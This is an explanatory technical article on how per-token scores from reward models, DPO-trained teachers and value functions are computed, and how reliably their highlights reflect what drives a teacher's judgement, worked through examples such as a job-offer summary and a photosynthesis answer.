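# Which tokens drive a value-trained teacher's judgement: highlighting methods and their reliability

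## What a value-trained teacher is, and what a highlighted token claims

A value-trained teacher is a model that has learned which responses are better from people's choices between them. Developers use its judgements to train a second model, the student. Each judgement usually covers a whole response, but several methods break it down into a number for each word or piece of a word, and software shows these numbers as coloured text. Whether the judgement rests on the highlighted words, as a reader would naturally suppose, depends on the kind of teacher and on what the numbers measure.

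### Tokens, logits and preferences

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma has about 256,000 (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*). At every step the model takes the prefix, meaning the prompt and the response up to that point, and computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

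Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and after the prefix "The sky is" the logits were 3 for "blue", 1 for "clear" and 0 for "green". The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 23.8, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Developers often divide the logits by a number called the temperature first. A temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0%. Adding 10 to all three logits changes no probability, because it multiplies each exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. But as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q*, such a shift does change the rewards one gets by reading logits as forecasts of reward.

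The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per token, which makes probabilities easy to display token by token.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a reward r, and that

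P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A has a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives A an 82% chance of winning. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same 82%. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* stresses that only differences count, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. It is 0.20 if that probability was 82%, and 1.70 if the model ranked the two responses the wrong way round and gave the choice 18%.

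People's preferences fit this convenient formula badly. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences drift during labelling, change with context and framing, and have many dimensions, which the method reduces to one number. Some of the information about human preference that a highlight appears to reveal has therefore already been lost at this stage.

### Three kinds of teacher

The most direct kind of teacher is a reward model. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that reads the model's internal state at the last token and puts out a single number for the whole response. A standard reward model of this sort contains no token scores, so anyone who wants a coloured text has to construct them afterwards. (Lambert describes a relative, the outcome reward model, which does put out a number at every token. Its training target at each of those tokens is still the correctness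 of the final answer.)

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual goal of preference training, which is to gain as much reward as possible without straying far from a reference model, the copy of the language model from before this training. A parameter β sets the penalty for straying. The best possible model for this goal multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives an expression in the two models' probabilities, plus a rescaling term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the rescaling term cancels. Developers can therefore fit the language model to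 the preference pairs directly, and read its rating of a response from the log-ratio, which is the log-probability under the trained model minus the log-probability under the reference model.

A language model can also act as its own teacher when its prompt includes information that the student's prompt lacked. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. After the model wrote one, they added the feedback "Don't include n" to the prompt and had the same model recompute the probability of every token in its old answer. Gensyn's *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* interprets the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one as follows: above zero, the feedback reinforces the token, and below zero, it counts against the token.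 Such a teacher is value-trained only in a loose sense, because its standard comes from the feedback, which may be an error message or a correct solution, and doesn't have to be based on preference pairs.

### Why trainers want a score for every token

The student's trainers have a practical reason to want more than one number per response. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and applies the result equally to every token in that answer. One wrong operator in a 300-token program therefore counts against the other 299 tokens too. If every answer in a group fails, the differences are zero and the student learns nothing from them. Preference labels also apply to whole responses. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ko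 and colleagues, 2025) argues that a win-or-lose label doesn't show why a response won or by how much, and that this is a particular handicap for small students.

Token scores help in training. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, Hübotter and colleagues reached 48.8% accuracy with their feedback-based scores, against 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. But success in training is weak evidence that highlighting the scores shows which tokens matter. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) plotted raw scores of the same type on an answer to a coding problem. The scores were high almost everywhere, and "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" scored as high as the choice of algorithm. Training on such raw scores still beat GRPO by a wide margin in their tests on science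 questions.

### Two senses of "value"

In reinforcement learning, a value function takes a state and estimates the total reward still to come if a given policy carries on from there. For text, the state is the prefix and the policy is a language model. The definition doesn't specify what earns reward, so it applies equally well to points in a board game. Values in the moral sense are what people hold to be good or right, and Christian and colleagues use this sense when they describe reward models as encodings of human value judgements.

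Both senses of "value" apply to a model that learns from human preferences. In the standard procedure described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), developers train a reward model on preference data, then use it to train both the language model and its value function. People's choices therefore determine the reward, and the value function predicts that reward from an unfinished response. A high value at some prefix means that continuations from that point tend to score well with the reward model. It doesn't show that the text so far is morally good.

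The reward model can be a poor proxy, too. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models with similar training goals ranked the tokens very differently. They also found systematically low scores for words that refer to certain identity groups, possibly a side effect of training for harmlessness. A value function that predicts such a reward will also reproduce its distortions.

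### What a token score can measure

A highlight may answer any of three questions:

- which tokens the teacher gives a higher or lower probability than a comparison model does,
- after which tokens the expected outcome changes,
- which tokens the final score depends on.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Someone asks whether 91 is a prime number, and the student replies, "Good question! No, it is not prime." This is correct, since 91 is 7 times 13. Developers have a reward model that scores this reply 2.0, but scores it −2.0 if it ends with "Yes, it is prime" instead. Leaving out the friendly opening lowers the score by 0.2 in either case. The developers also have a DPO-trained language model, whose training has so far made it friendlier but hardly improved its arithmetic. The student is still identical to the reference model, and it answers "No" and "Yes" equally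 often.

| Token | Log-ratio, DPO model against reference model | Change in expected reward after the token | Loss of reward if one removes the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.79 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| No | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| not | 0.01 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

The log-ratio picks out "Good", because the DPO model gives that opening a probability of 30% and the reference model gives it 5%. The two models barely differ on "No", at 55% and 50%. The expected reward picks out "No" instead. Before "No", the student is as likely to end with a reward of 2.0 as −2.0, which averages to zero. After "No", it will almost certainly finish with a correct answer, so "not" adds almost nothing. Yet the reward model's score for the finished reply depends most on "not". Removing it leaves "No, it is prime", whereas the reply still answers the question if "No" is removed. Replacing "No" with "Yes" would be a different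 test and might give a different figure.

The gap between log-ratio and expected reward comes partly from incomplete training. A model at the exact optimum of the DPO objective for these rewards, with β set to 1, would give "No" a probability of 98% and "Good" only 6%. Its log-ratios would be about 0.68 and 0.19, which rank the two tokens in the same order as the changes in expected reward. For teachers that see feedback, Shen and colleagues prove that a token's log-ratio equals the change in the feedback's log-probability from adding that token. The proof assumes that the model's predictions with and without the feedback are consistent with one joint probability distribution over responses and feedback. They call this a modelling interpretation, and training does not guarantee it.

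Neither result shows what the final score depends on. "No" and "not" carry much the same information, and a left-to-right forecast credits whichever comes first. Even when the token scores add up exactly to the teacher's total, as DPO log-ratios do, removing one token changes the prefix for every later token, which changes their scores too.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. A plausible highlight marks the tokens a human reader would expect to matter, while a faithful one marks the tokens the model's judgement depends on. In the reply about 91, "No" is a plausible highlight because it is the answer, but the reward model's score hardly depends on it. "Good" looks implausible as a highlight,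 but it correctly marks where the DPO model departs most from its reference model.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble those of human annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

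Usefulness is no better a guide, as they illustrate with a fictional system. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Its users soon do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

A heat-map can be read as a testable claim that some parts of the input matter more to the model's decision than others. The most common test is to erase the marked tokens and see whether the decision changes, or erase the unmarked ones and see whether it stays the same. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds the condition that an explanation must be able to fail the test, and cites earlier work on methods that explain nothing about the model because their output stays the same when the model's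 weights are randomised.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses some of it. They call for judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give different results on different tasks and models.

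## A preference-tuned teacher's log-ratio: the job-offer summary

A teacher trained with DPO rates a response by how much more probable preference training has made it. This rating splits into token scores without further training or an extra model. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues used such scores to colour two summaries of a Reddit post about a job offer, one of which contained errors they had planted. They reported that the colours highlighted the errors.

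### From a whole response to its tokens

DPO originally treated a whole response as a single choice. Rafailov and colleagues rederive it by treating each token as a separate choice. Each token may receive a reward r, and the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses by their total rewards.

The best possible policy for such rewards, given the penalty β for straying from the reference model, satisfies two equations. Let V be the total that this policy can still expect from the prefix, net of the penalty (the soft value function), and let Q be the corresponding total once it has chosen a particular token. Then

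p*(token | prefix) = e^((Q − V) / β),

so a token is more probable the closer its Q comes to V. The other equation splits Q into what the token brings at once and what follows:

Q = r + β log p_ref(token | prefix) + V′,

where V′ is the soft value of the prefix with the token added. The logarithm of the first equation is β log p* = Q − V. Substituting for Q and moving the reference model's term to the left gives

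β log p* − β log p_ref = r + V′ − V.

The left side, β times the log-ratio, is the token score, and computing it requires only the two models' probabilities. At the optimum, this score equals the right side, which is the token's own reward plus the change in prospects that the token causes.

Adding up a response's token scores cancels the intermediate values, because V′ after one token equals V before the next. V is zero after the last token, so the total is the sum of the rewards minus the soft value of the bare prompt. This soft value cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as the rescaling term did in the original derivation. The token scores add up to the rating that DPO training uses for the whole response, called the implicit reward because no separate reward model computes it.

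Suppose the trained model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 60%, 20% and 90%, and the reference model gives them 30%, 40% and 60%. The log-ratios are 0.69, −0.69 and 0.41, and their sum is 0.41. The whole response has a probability of 10.8% under the trained model and 7.2% under the reference model, and the logarithm of 10.8/7.2 is also 0.41. Multiplying each log-ratio by a β of 0.1 gives token scores of 0.069, −0.069 and 0.041.

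Labels for whole responses can produce different scores for individual tokens. In standard preference training, the reward r is zero until the last token, so the optimal score at every earlier token is V′ − V. A token that makes a bad ending more likely therefore gets a negative score as soon as it appears, even though nobody labelled that token.

A real teacher only approximates the best possible policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove a weaker result that also covers real models: any language model's logits are the optimal Q for some token reward, though that reward may be erratic. One can therefore compute log-ratios for any two language models that share a vocabulary and colour a text with them, so a neat pattern of colours does not prove that the scores have much to do with people's preferences.

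### Two errors in a summary

The experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, and a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. The reference model was the same model after supervised fine-tuning. In one post, the writer had told an interviewer they expected $38,000 to $45,000, was offered $38,000, and wonders whether to negotiate. The correct summary mentions the 38k offer, the writer's lack of leverage and the "great entry level position". Rafailov and colleagues made a second version of the summary, changing only the offer to 250k and "entry level" to "management". They then computed the score of every token in both versions and coloured the tokens by score, with darker colours for higher scores.

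They report that the model highlights both errors while the other tokens keep similar scores. They are most interested in the error at "management". The prefix already contains a false salary by then, yet the tokens in between have ordinary scores and the model still identifies the new error. They take this as a promising sign that the teacher can combine what it has learned from different training examples. An appendix adds two more altered summaries. One changes a runner's shin splints to a "busted knee", and the other adds an "iPhone" to a question about cameras for music videos. According to the paper, the model finds the wrong words in both and classifies all three pairs correctly.

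Rafailov and colleagues call these observations qualitative and ask for a larger study. Three pairs are very few, and the planted errors also stand out for reasons unrelated to truth. For example, "250k" is an unusual number to follow a post that mentions 38k, 41k and 45k. A log-ratio depends only on the proportion between two probabilities, so a rare token that rises from 0.001% to 0.004% is coloured as strongly as one that rises from 20% to 80%. Scoring a summary with correct but unusual wording, such as "thirty-eight grand", would help show whether the colour marks errors or unusual wording.

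The same paper also tests the total scores of whole responses, though not the scores of individual tokens. If the theory holds, searching for responses that are probable under the trained model amounts to searching for high reward. When the model kept five candidate continuations at a time instead of one, its win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. Higher total scores seem to go with better summaries only up to a point.

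### Whether the errors are dark or pale

Neither the caption nor the text states whether the wrong tokens in the job-offer summary score high or low. A high score means that preference training made the token more probable. If "250k" is dark, training made the false salary more probable, and the token counts in favour of the altered summary, whereas a pale "250k" would count against it.

The reported ranking fits pale errors better than dark ones. Since the model classifies the pair correctly, the altered summary must have the lower total. If the unchanged words score about the same in both versions, the two errors together must score lower than "38k" and "entry level" did. This doesn't quite settle the colour, because if the correct words add up to 0.3, the errors could add up to 0.2 and still be darker than most of their neighbours. But someone who reads dark patches as warnings may be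 interpreting the colours backwards.

Negative scores are also normal in a good response, so comparing a token's score with that of the token it replaced is more informative than checking whether it is above zero. Rafailov and colleagues show that the average score is never above zero on text sampled from the reference model. For example, if the reference model gives two possible next tokens 50% each and the trained model gives them 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22 on the reference model's text. If the trained model writes the text, it picks the favoured token more often and the average is 0.19. The colours therefore depend partly on where the text came from. Developers also commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. The scores of preferred and rejected responses then both tend to fall during training, while the gap between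 them grows.

### Other examples with known errors

Other papers report how errors score, and their examples disagree. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), an example prompt asks for the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order, and for the first number in the sorted list. A DPO model gave lower scores to several wrong tokens in the rejected answer, including "13". Its other scores were nearly uniform and gave little indication of what made the preferred answer better. DPO still ranked 72.19% of held-out pairs from the same preference dataset correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A teacher can evidently compare responses fairly well even when its scores hardly distinguish one token from another.

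Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train models that turn questions into database queries, with pairs of correct and incorrect queries as the preference data. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on queries without written-out reasoning, the share of its queries that would not run rose from 2.0% to 19.6%. Its accuracy peaked and then dropped, while the average implicit reward it gave its own output kept rising. In one of the broken queries, a wrong token that never occurs in the training data has an exceptionally high score. This highlight is faithful, since the model does rate the token highly, but the rating is bad. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) similarly says that high scores in rejected responses typically mark excessive confidence in low-quality text.

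Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, coloured a preferred and a rejected answer to a grade-school maths problem. The DPO scores were large at line breaks in both answers, but not at the amounts that decide whether the answer is right, including the wrong figure "$135". They attribute this to two features of DPO. First, it uses the same probabilities to write text and to rate it, so a model that is confidently wrong rewards its own mistakes. Second, the reference model's uncertainty can cause outliers.

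A log-ratio can also miss an error if the reference model already gave it a very low probability, as it may have done with "$135", because preference training then had little left to change. If both models give a wrong number a probability of 0.01%, its score is zero and it gets no colour, although the teacher would almost never write it. A large score at a line break may likewise be accurate, if training mainly changed how the model lays out its answers.

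Chen and colleagues propose a separate model that scores each token given its prefix. Training raises the average score of preferred responses relative to rejected ones and needs no reference model. In their illustration, the model rewards the correct "0.05" and penalises "$135". They also found that reward models that rank whole responses more accurately do not necessarily train better students, so ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of token scores.

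| Example | Known error | Log-ratio score of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Job offer (Rafailov and colleagues) | "250k", "management" | Highlighted, direction not stated |
| Running injury (Rafailov and colleagues) | "busted knee" | Identified, direction not stated |
| Camera (Rafailov and colleagues) | "iPhone" | Identified, direction not stated |
| Ordering numbers (*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*) | "13" and others | Low |
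| Database query (Liu and colleagues) | A token absent from the training data | Exceptionally high |
| Maths problem (Chen and colleagues) | "$135" | Overlooked |

These are single illustrations, and several come from researchers arguing for a rival method. A proper test would take many responses with errors at known positions, add harmless edits of similar length as controls, and count how often an error scores lower than a harmless edit.

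### Many token rewards behind the same preferences

Even a perfect DPO teacher would leave a question open about the reward behind people's choices. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each prefix, and add to every token's reward the change in Φ from before the token to after it:

new reward = r + Φ(prefix with the token) − Φ(prefix).

This is potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues show that it also leaves the preferences unchanged. This is because the intermediate values of Φ cancel in the total, as before, leaving only Φ at the end and Φ at the prompt. If Φ is zero for all finished responses, only the prompt term remains, and it is the same for any two responses to the same prompt.

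Suppose the three tokens of a response earn 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. Let Φ be 0 at the prompt, 0.8 after the first token, and 0 after the second and third. The new rewards are

- 0.2 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.0,
- 0.9 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.1,
- 0.1 + 0 − 0 = 0.1.

Both sets of rewards add up to 1.2. A heat-map would be darkest on the second token for the original rewards and on the first token for the new ones. No amount of preference data on whole responses could show which set is right, because both predict the same choices.

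The log-ratio does not have this ambiguity. Both sets of rewards lead to the same best policy, so they give the same log-ratios against a given reference model. Shaping changes r, but the resulting changes in V cancel this out, leaving r + V′ − V the same. DPO therefore selects one way of dividing up the total, which credits each token with its own reward plus the change in V.

Suppose the job-offer summary loses 1 point for a false salary, nothing the model writes later can repair the error, and nothing else earns or loses points. One version of the reward deducts the point at "250", and another deducts it at the last token. With β set to 1 and a reference probability of 1% for "250", that token scores −0.99 under the best policy for either version, and all the other tokens score zero or very close to it. The scores therefore show where the summary went wrong, but they don't show that the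 people who compared the summaries objected at that word or judged the text word by word.

A log-ratio measures exactly how much preference training changed the probability of a token after a given prefix. It does not show which part of the prefix caused the change. If "250k" has a low score, the teacher may have compared it with the post, or it may give low scores to large salaries in any summary. Rafailov and colleagues altered the summaries but not the posts. Changing the post so that the offer is 250k would separate the two explanations, since a teacher that uses the post should then penalise "38k" instead.

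### Highlights that shift during training

The log-ratio of a DPO model is zero for every token when training starts, because the trained model and the reference model are still identical. To see how the log-ratios change during training, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and scored the same 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of the log-ratio, so a strong penalty counted as much as a strong reward. Only 56% of the top tokens were the same in the early and late stages.

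The paper also makes this comparison for a weight called credit, which sets how much each token counts in its own version of DPO. A small network computes credit from the size of the log-ratio and the reference model's entropy, which is how widely that model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In a separate training run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth by credit at an early checkpoint were still in the top fifth at the end. Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 20% on average, so the early and final rankings are only weakly related. This lower figure applies to the learned weights, not to the raw log-ratios that a highlight would normally show.

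Zhao and colleagues conclude that the strong colours Chen and colleagues observed on line breaks reflect an early stage of training, not an inherent fault of the log-ratio. Their evidence is that the ranking of tokens gradually settles. But they measure this by comparing each checkpoint with the final one, so the agreement has to reach 100% at the end, and a ranking can also settle on the wrong tokens.

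Across the second half of the training checkpoints, token scores varied most where the reference model's entropy was high (rank correlation 0.86). At these positions the model spreads its probability over many tokens, and small changes in the model change the log-ratio a lot, so a strong highlight may be a learned preference or noise. In the job-offer summary, many words could follow "overall its a great", so the score of "management" is probably less stable than that of a word with few alternatives. Anyone who shows a log-ratio heat-map could check its stability with little extra work by computing the log-ratios at several late checkpoints and marking only the tokens that stand out in all of them.

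The weights that Zhao and colleagues derive from these scores mostly help in training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their method won 50.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for following instructions, against 40.8% for ordinary DPO. When they computed the weights once, early in training, and kept them fixed, the win rate was only 41.2%. The exception was MT-Bench, where a judge model gives absolute marks and the score fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The tokens with high weights tended to be instructions and variable names in code, and characters' names in stories. In poems, line breaks could also get high weights, which is reasonable because the lines matter. On potential-based shaping, they concede that token rewards are not unique, and they use the log-ratio as a convention that anyone with the same two models can reproduce.

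### Sensitivity to wording

A stable, accurate highlight can still reveal a shallow judgement. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared DPO-style implicit reward models with standard reward models, which they call explicit, in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They used the same language models, preference data and training objective for both, so only the way of computing the reward differed. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then tested how often each ranked the better response higher.

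The implicit models usually did worse than the explicit models on new responses of the kind they were trained on, and on paraphrased or translated responses. On maths and code, which were new subjects for both, they did as well or better. They are therefore weaker at handling changes in wording than at handling unfamiliar subjects.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. It can rate every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if its probability of writing a correct response grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). When δ equals β, this factor is about 2.7, which makes no practical difference to a model that succeeds once in a billion attempts. They also trained models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. The implicit model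 judged 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but could not produce a single correct route.

Their own explanation is based on how the rewards change during training. An explicit model's reward depends on its internal state, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar states, so raising the reward of one raises the other's too. An implicit model's reward depends much more on the particular tokens, so training that raises one response's reward may not affect, or may even lower, the reward of a differently worded response with the same meaning. For instance, making "38k" more probable takes probability away from other tokens at that position, which may include the start of "thirty-eight thousand".

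A DPO teacher's judgement depends more on individual tokens than an explicit reward model's does, which makes it a natural subject for token scores. But it responds partly to the choice of words, which makes a highlight harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues measured rankings of whole responses, so their results do not identify which tokens carried these superficial cues. Paraphrases like theirs could also test a highlight. If "250k" stands out in the altered summary because the offer is false, then "a quarter of a million" should stand out in the same place.

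## Changes in the teacher's value function: the photosynthesis answer

When reward arrives only at the end of a response, an ideal DPO teacher's score for every earlier token equals the change in soft value that the token causes. Kwon and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compute this change from the teacher's logits alone, without a reference model. They used these changes to train small language models and to mark the most important tokens in a sentence about photosynthesis.

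Their method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), needs a large teacher trained with DPO, a smaller student and a fixed set of preference pairs. The student learns from the pairs much as in ordinary DPO, while the teacher's values indicate how much better the preferred response is. Many earlier methods made the student imitate the teacher's probabilities, which Kwon and colleagues argue can conflict with the preference data.

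### From logits to a value

The value of a prefix is

V(prefix) = β log Σ e^(logit / β),

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the value after it minus the value before it. The formula treats the teacher's logits as Q, the total that the best policy can expect after choosing each token. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) already read logits this way two years before DPO.

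Suppose β is 1 and the teacher has reached "plants convert". The table uses invented logits and includes only three possible next tokens at each step to keep the sums short.

| Prefix | Logits of the next tokens | Sum of exponentials | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| plants convert | 2 (sunlight), 1 (water), 0 (energy) | 11.11 | 2.41 |
| plants convert sunlight | 4, 2, 1 | 64.71 | 4.17 |
| plants convert water | 2, 2, 1 | 17.50 | 2.86 |

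"Sunlight" scores 4.17 − 2.41 = 1.76, and "water" scores 0.45. The value before the token is the same for both, so the difference comes entirely from the logits at the next step. The score does not directly depend on how probable "sunlight" was.

Kwon and colleagues interpret the value as a soft count of the good choices available at a prefix, so several weaker continuations can give a prefix a higher value than one strong continuation. A prefix with one plausible continuation at a logit of 5 has a value of 5.00, while a prefix with ten continuations, each at a logit of 3, has a value of 5.30. With β at 0.5, the values become 5.00 and 4.15, which reverses the order.

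The choice of β can therefore change which token ranks highest. Kwon and colleagues trained their teacher with a β of 0.05, but their students did best when the β in the value formula was 2. The theory fixes the formula's β at 1, because a DPO teacher's Q is its logits times its training β, plus an unknown constant at each prefix. Apart from those constants, its value is proportional to what the formula gives with β at 1. A β of 2 helped the students, but the derivation doesn't justify using it for highlighting.

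### One sentence about photosynthesis

The question in the figure is "How does photosynthesis work?" In the one-sentence answer, plants turn "sunlight, water, and carbon dioxide into glucose and oxygen", using chlorophyll "to capture energy". Kwon and colleagues print this sentence three times, once each for the DPO teacher, a student trained with ordinary DPO, and a student trained with TVKD, and mark each model's three highest-scoring tokens in red.

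The paper reports that the TVKD student's highlights match the teacher's, with words such as "sunlight", "chlorophyll" and "capture", which it describes as conceptually central to photosynthesis. It concludes that the TVKD student has inherited the teacher's way of modelling reward. The DPO student had the same training objective as the teacher, and the paper attributes the differences in its value function to its smaller size.

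The match is probably not luck, since two models that each picked three of the sentence's 18 words at random would agree on all three once in 816 attempts. It is evidence that training made the student's and teacher's value functions more alike, at least on this sentence. But the match would be just as good if both had marked "and", "into" and "using", and the figure doesn't test whether the teacher's rating of the answer depends on "chlorophyll".

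The case for the highlights rests on their plausibility, which is debatable. A biology teacher might well have marked "glucose" and "oxygen", the products of photosynthesis, before "capture". The job-offer summary had planted errors that a good highlight should find, but the photosynthesis answer has no errors and no rival answer, so nobody can say which three tokens would have been correct. A first test would be to replace "chlorophyll" with "haemoglobin", since the value should then fall at that word, but the test would have to be repeated with many sentences and many errors.

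### A constant that changes the highlights but not the teacher

The main difficulty is in the value formula. If a position has two possible tokens with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%, and the value is 2.31 when β is 1. Adding the same number to both logits never changes the probabilities, but adding 3 raises the value to 5.31.

When β is 1, subtracting the value from a logit gives the log-probability. Here 2 − 2.31 is −0.31, the logarithm of 73.1%. The softmax discards the value, so no one could work it out from the teacher's probabilities, even knowing all of them after every possible prefix. Anyone who uses log-probabilities in the formula instead of raw logits, perhaps because a company's interface provides nothing else, will get a value of zero at every prefix and a score of zero for every token.

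Suppose the teacher's logits after "into" in the photosynthesis sentence were all 3 higher. The score of "into" would rise by 3 and the score of the next word, "glucose", would fall by 3, which might well put "into" among the top three. The altered teacher would still write each text with the same probability as the original teacher. A DPO teacher's ratings depend only on probabilities, so each response would also keep its rating. Since the two teachers would make the same judgements but produce different highlights, at least one of the highlights could not be faithful.

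Setting β to a value other than 1 does not solve the problem. With β at 2, logits of 2 and 1 give a value of 2.95, of which 0.63 depends only on the probabilities. That part grows as the teacher spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens, so it reflects uncertainty about the next token. The rest still changes with the constant.

Kwon and colleagues base their formula on work by Rafailov and colleagues, who acknowledge that the logits can be shifted this way and add that the values along a response may not be smooth. Rafailov and colleagues' own coloured summaries avoid the problem because log-ratios use only probabilities. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) fine-tunes language models by treating their logits as Q. It warns that the value implied by the initial logits "can be arbitrarily inaccurate", since only the differences between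 logits at the same position have to be right.

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when trainers ignore this. It considers a model that is identical to its reference model, in a setting where no token earns any reward. The model is already optimal, so training should change nothing. But putting the raw logits into a standard loss for learning Q gives a nonzero loss, proportional to the sum of the squared changes in raw value from one token to the next. With β at 1, these changes are the token scores that Kwon and colleagues display, but here they appear as errors, since there is no reward to forecast.

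Clavier and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the reference model's raw value from the trained model's at each prefix. The same correction would suit highlights. Suppose a token raises the teacher's value from 2.40 to 5.20 and the reference model's from 2.31 to 5.31. After the subtraction, the teacher's value goes from 0.09 before the token to −0.11 after it, so the token's score is −0.20 instead of 2.80. The correction removes constants the teacher inherited from the reference model, but not those that arose during DPO training.

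### Could the constant carry information?

A defender of these highlights can answer that the constants in a real teacher are not arbitrary, because training fixes the weights and the weights determine the logits. The constant at each prefix might reflect how well the response is going.

Some recent theory seems to support this. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that the logits of any model trained on next-token prediction are the optimal Q for a certain objective in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from demonstrations. The proof assumes the training text comes from near-optimal experts. *LC-ERD* (2026) also equates logits with Q and concludes that pre-training builds a reward function into them. On this account, the reward for a token is its logit minus the value of the prefix ending in that token.

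But next-token training adjusts a model to make the observed text probable, and adding the same constant to every logit at a position doesn't change the probabilities. So if one set of logits is optimal, every shifted version is too, each with its own values and rewards. The proof shows that the logits are an optimal Q, but it gives no reason to treat their constants as more meaningful than any others.

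The derived reward can also rank tokens differently from the change in value. In the example above, "sunlight" has a logit of 2 and a following value of 4.17, so its reward is 2 − 4.17 = −2.17. The reward for "water" is higher, at 1 − 2.86 = −1.86, even though "sunlight" has the higher change in value and both measures come from the same logits. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same equations but, unlike Kwon and colleagues, removes the value from its training signal to reduce random variation and a bias related to length.

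The constant acquires a meaning if training depends on it. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *ShiQ* both use losses that compare Q at one token with the value at the next, which ties the constants at neighbouring positions together. The first also sets the value at the end of a response to zero. DPO has no such loss, and its training signal pushes some logits up and others down by amounts that add up to zero at each position. In the two-token case, raising the more probable token means a push of +0.27 on its logit and −0.27 on the other. The average logit can still drift because all positions share the same weights, but the loss never corrects the drift.

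Trainers can also fix the constant by penalising the square of the value (computed with β at 1) at every position. That would weaken the defence, because the penalty pulls every value towards zero whether the response is going well or badly. If the penalty worked perfectly, every token score would be zero; otherwise, the scores would show where it had fallen short.

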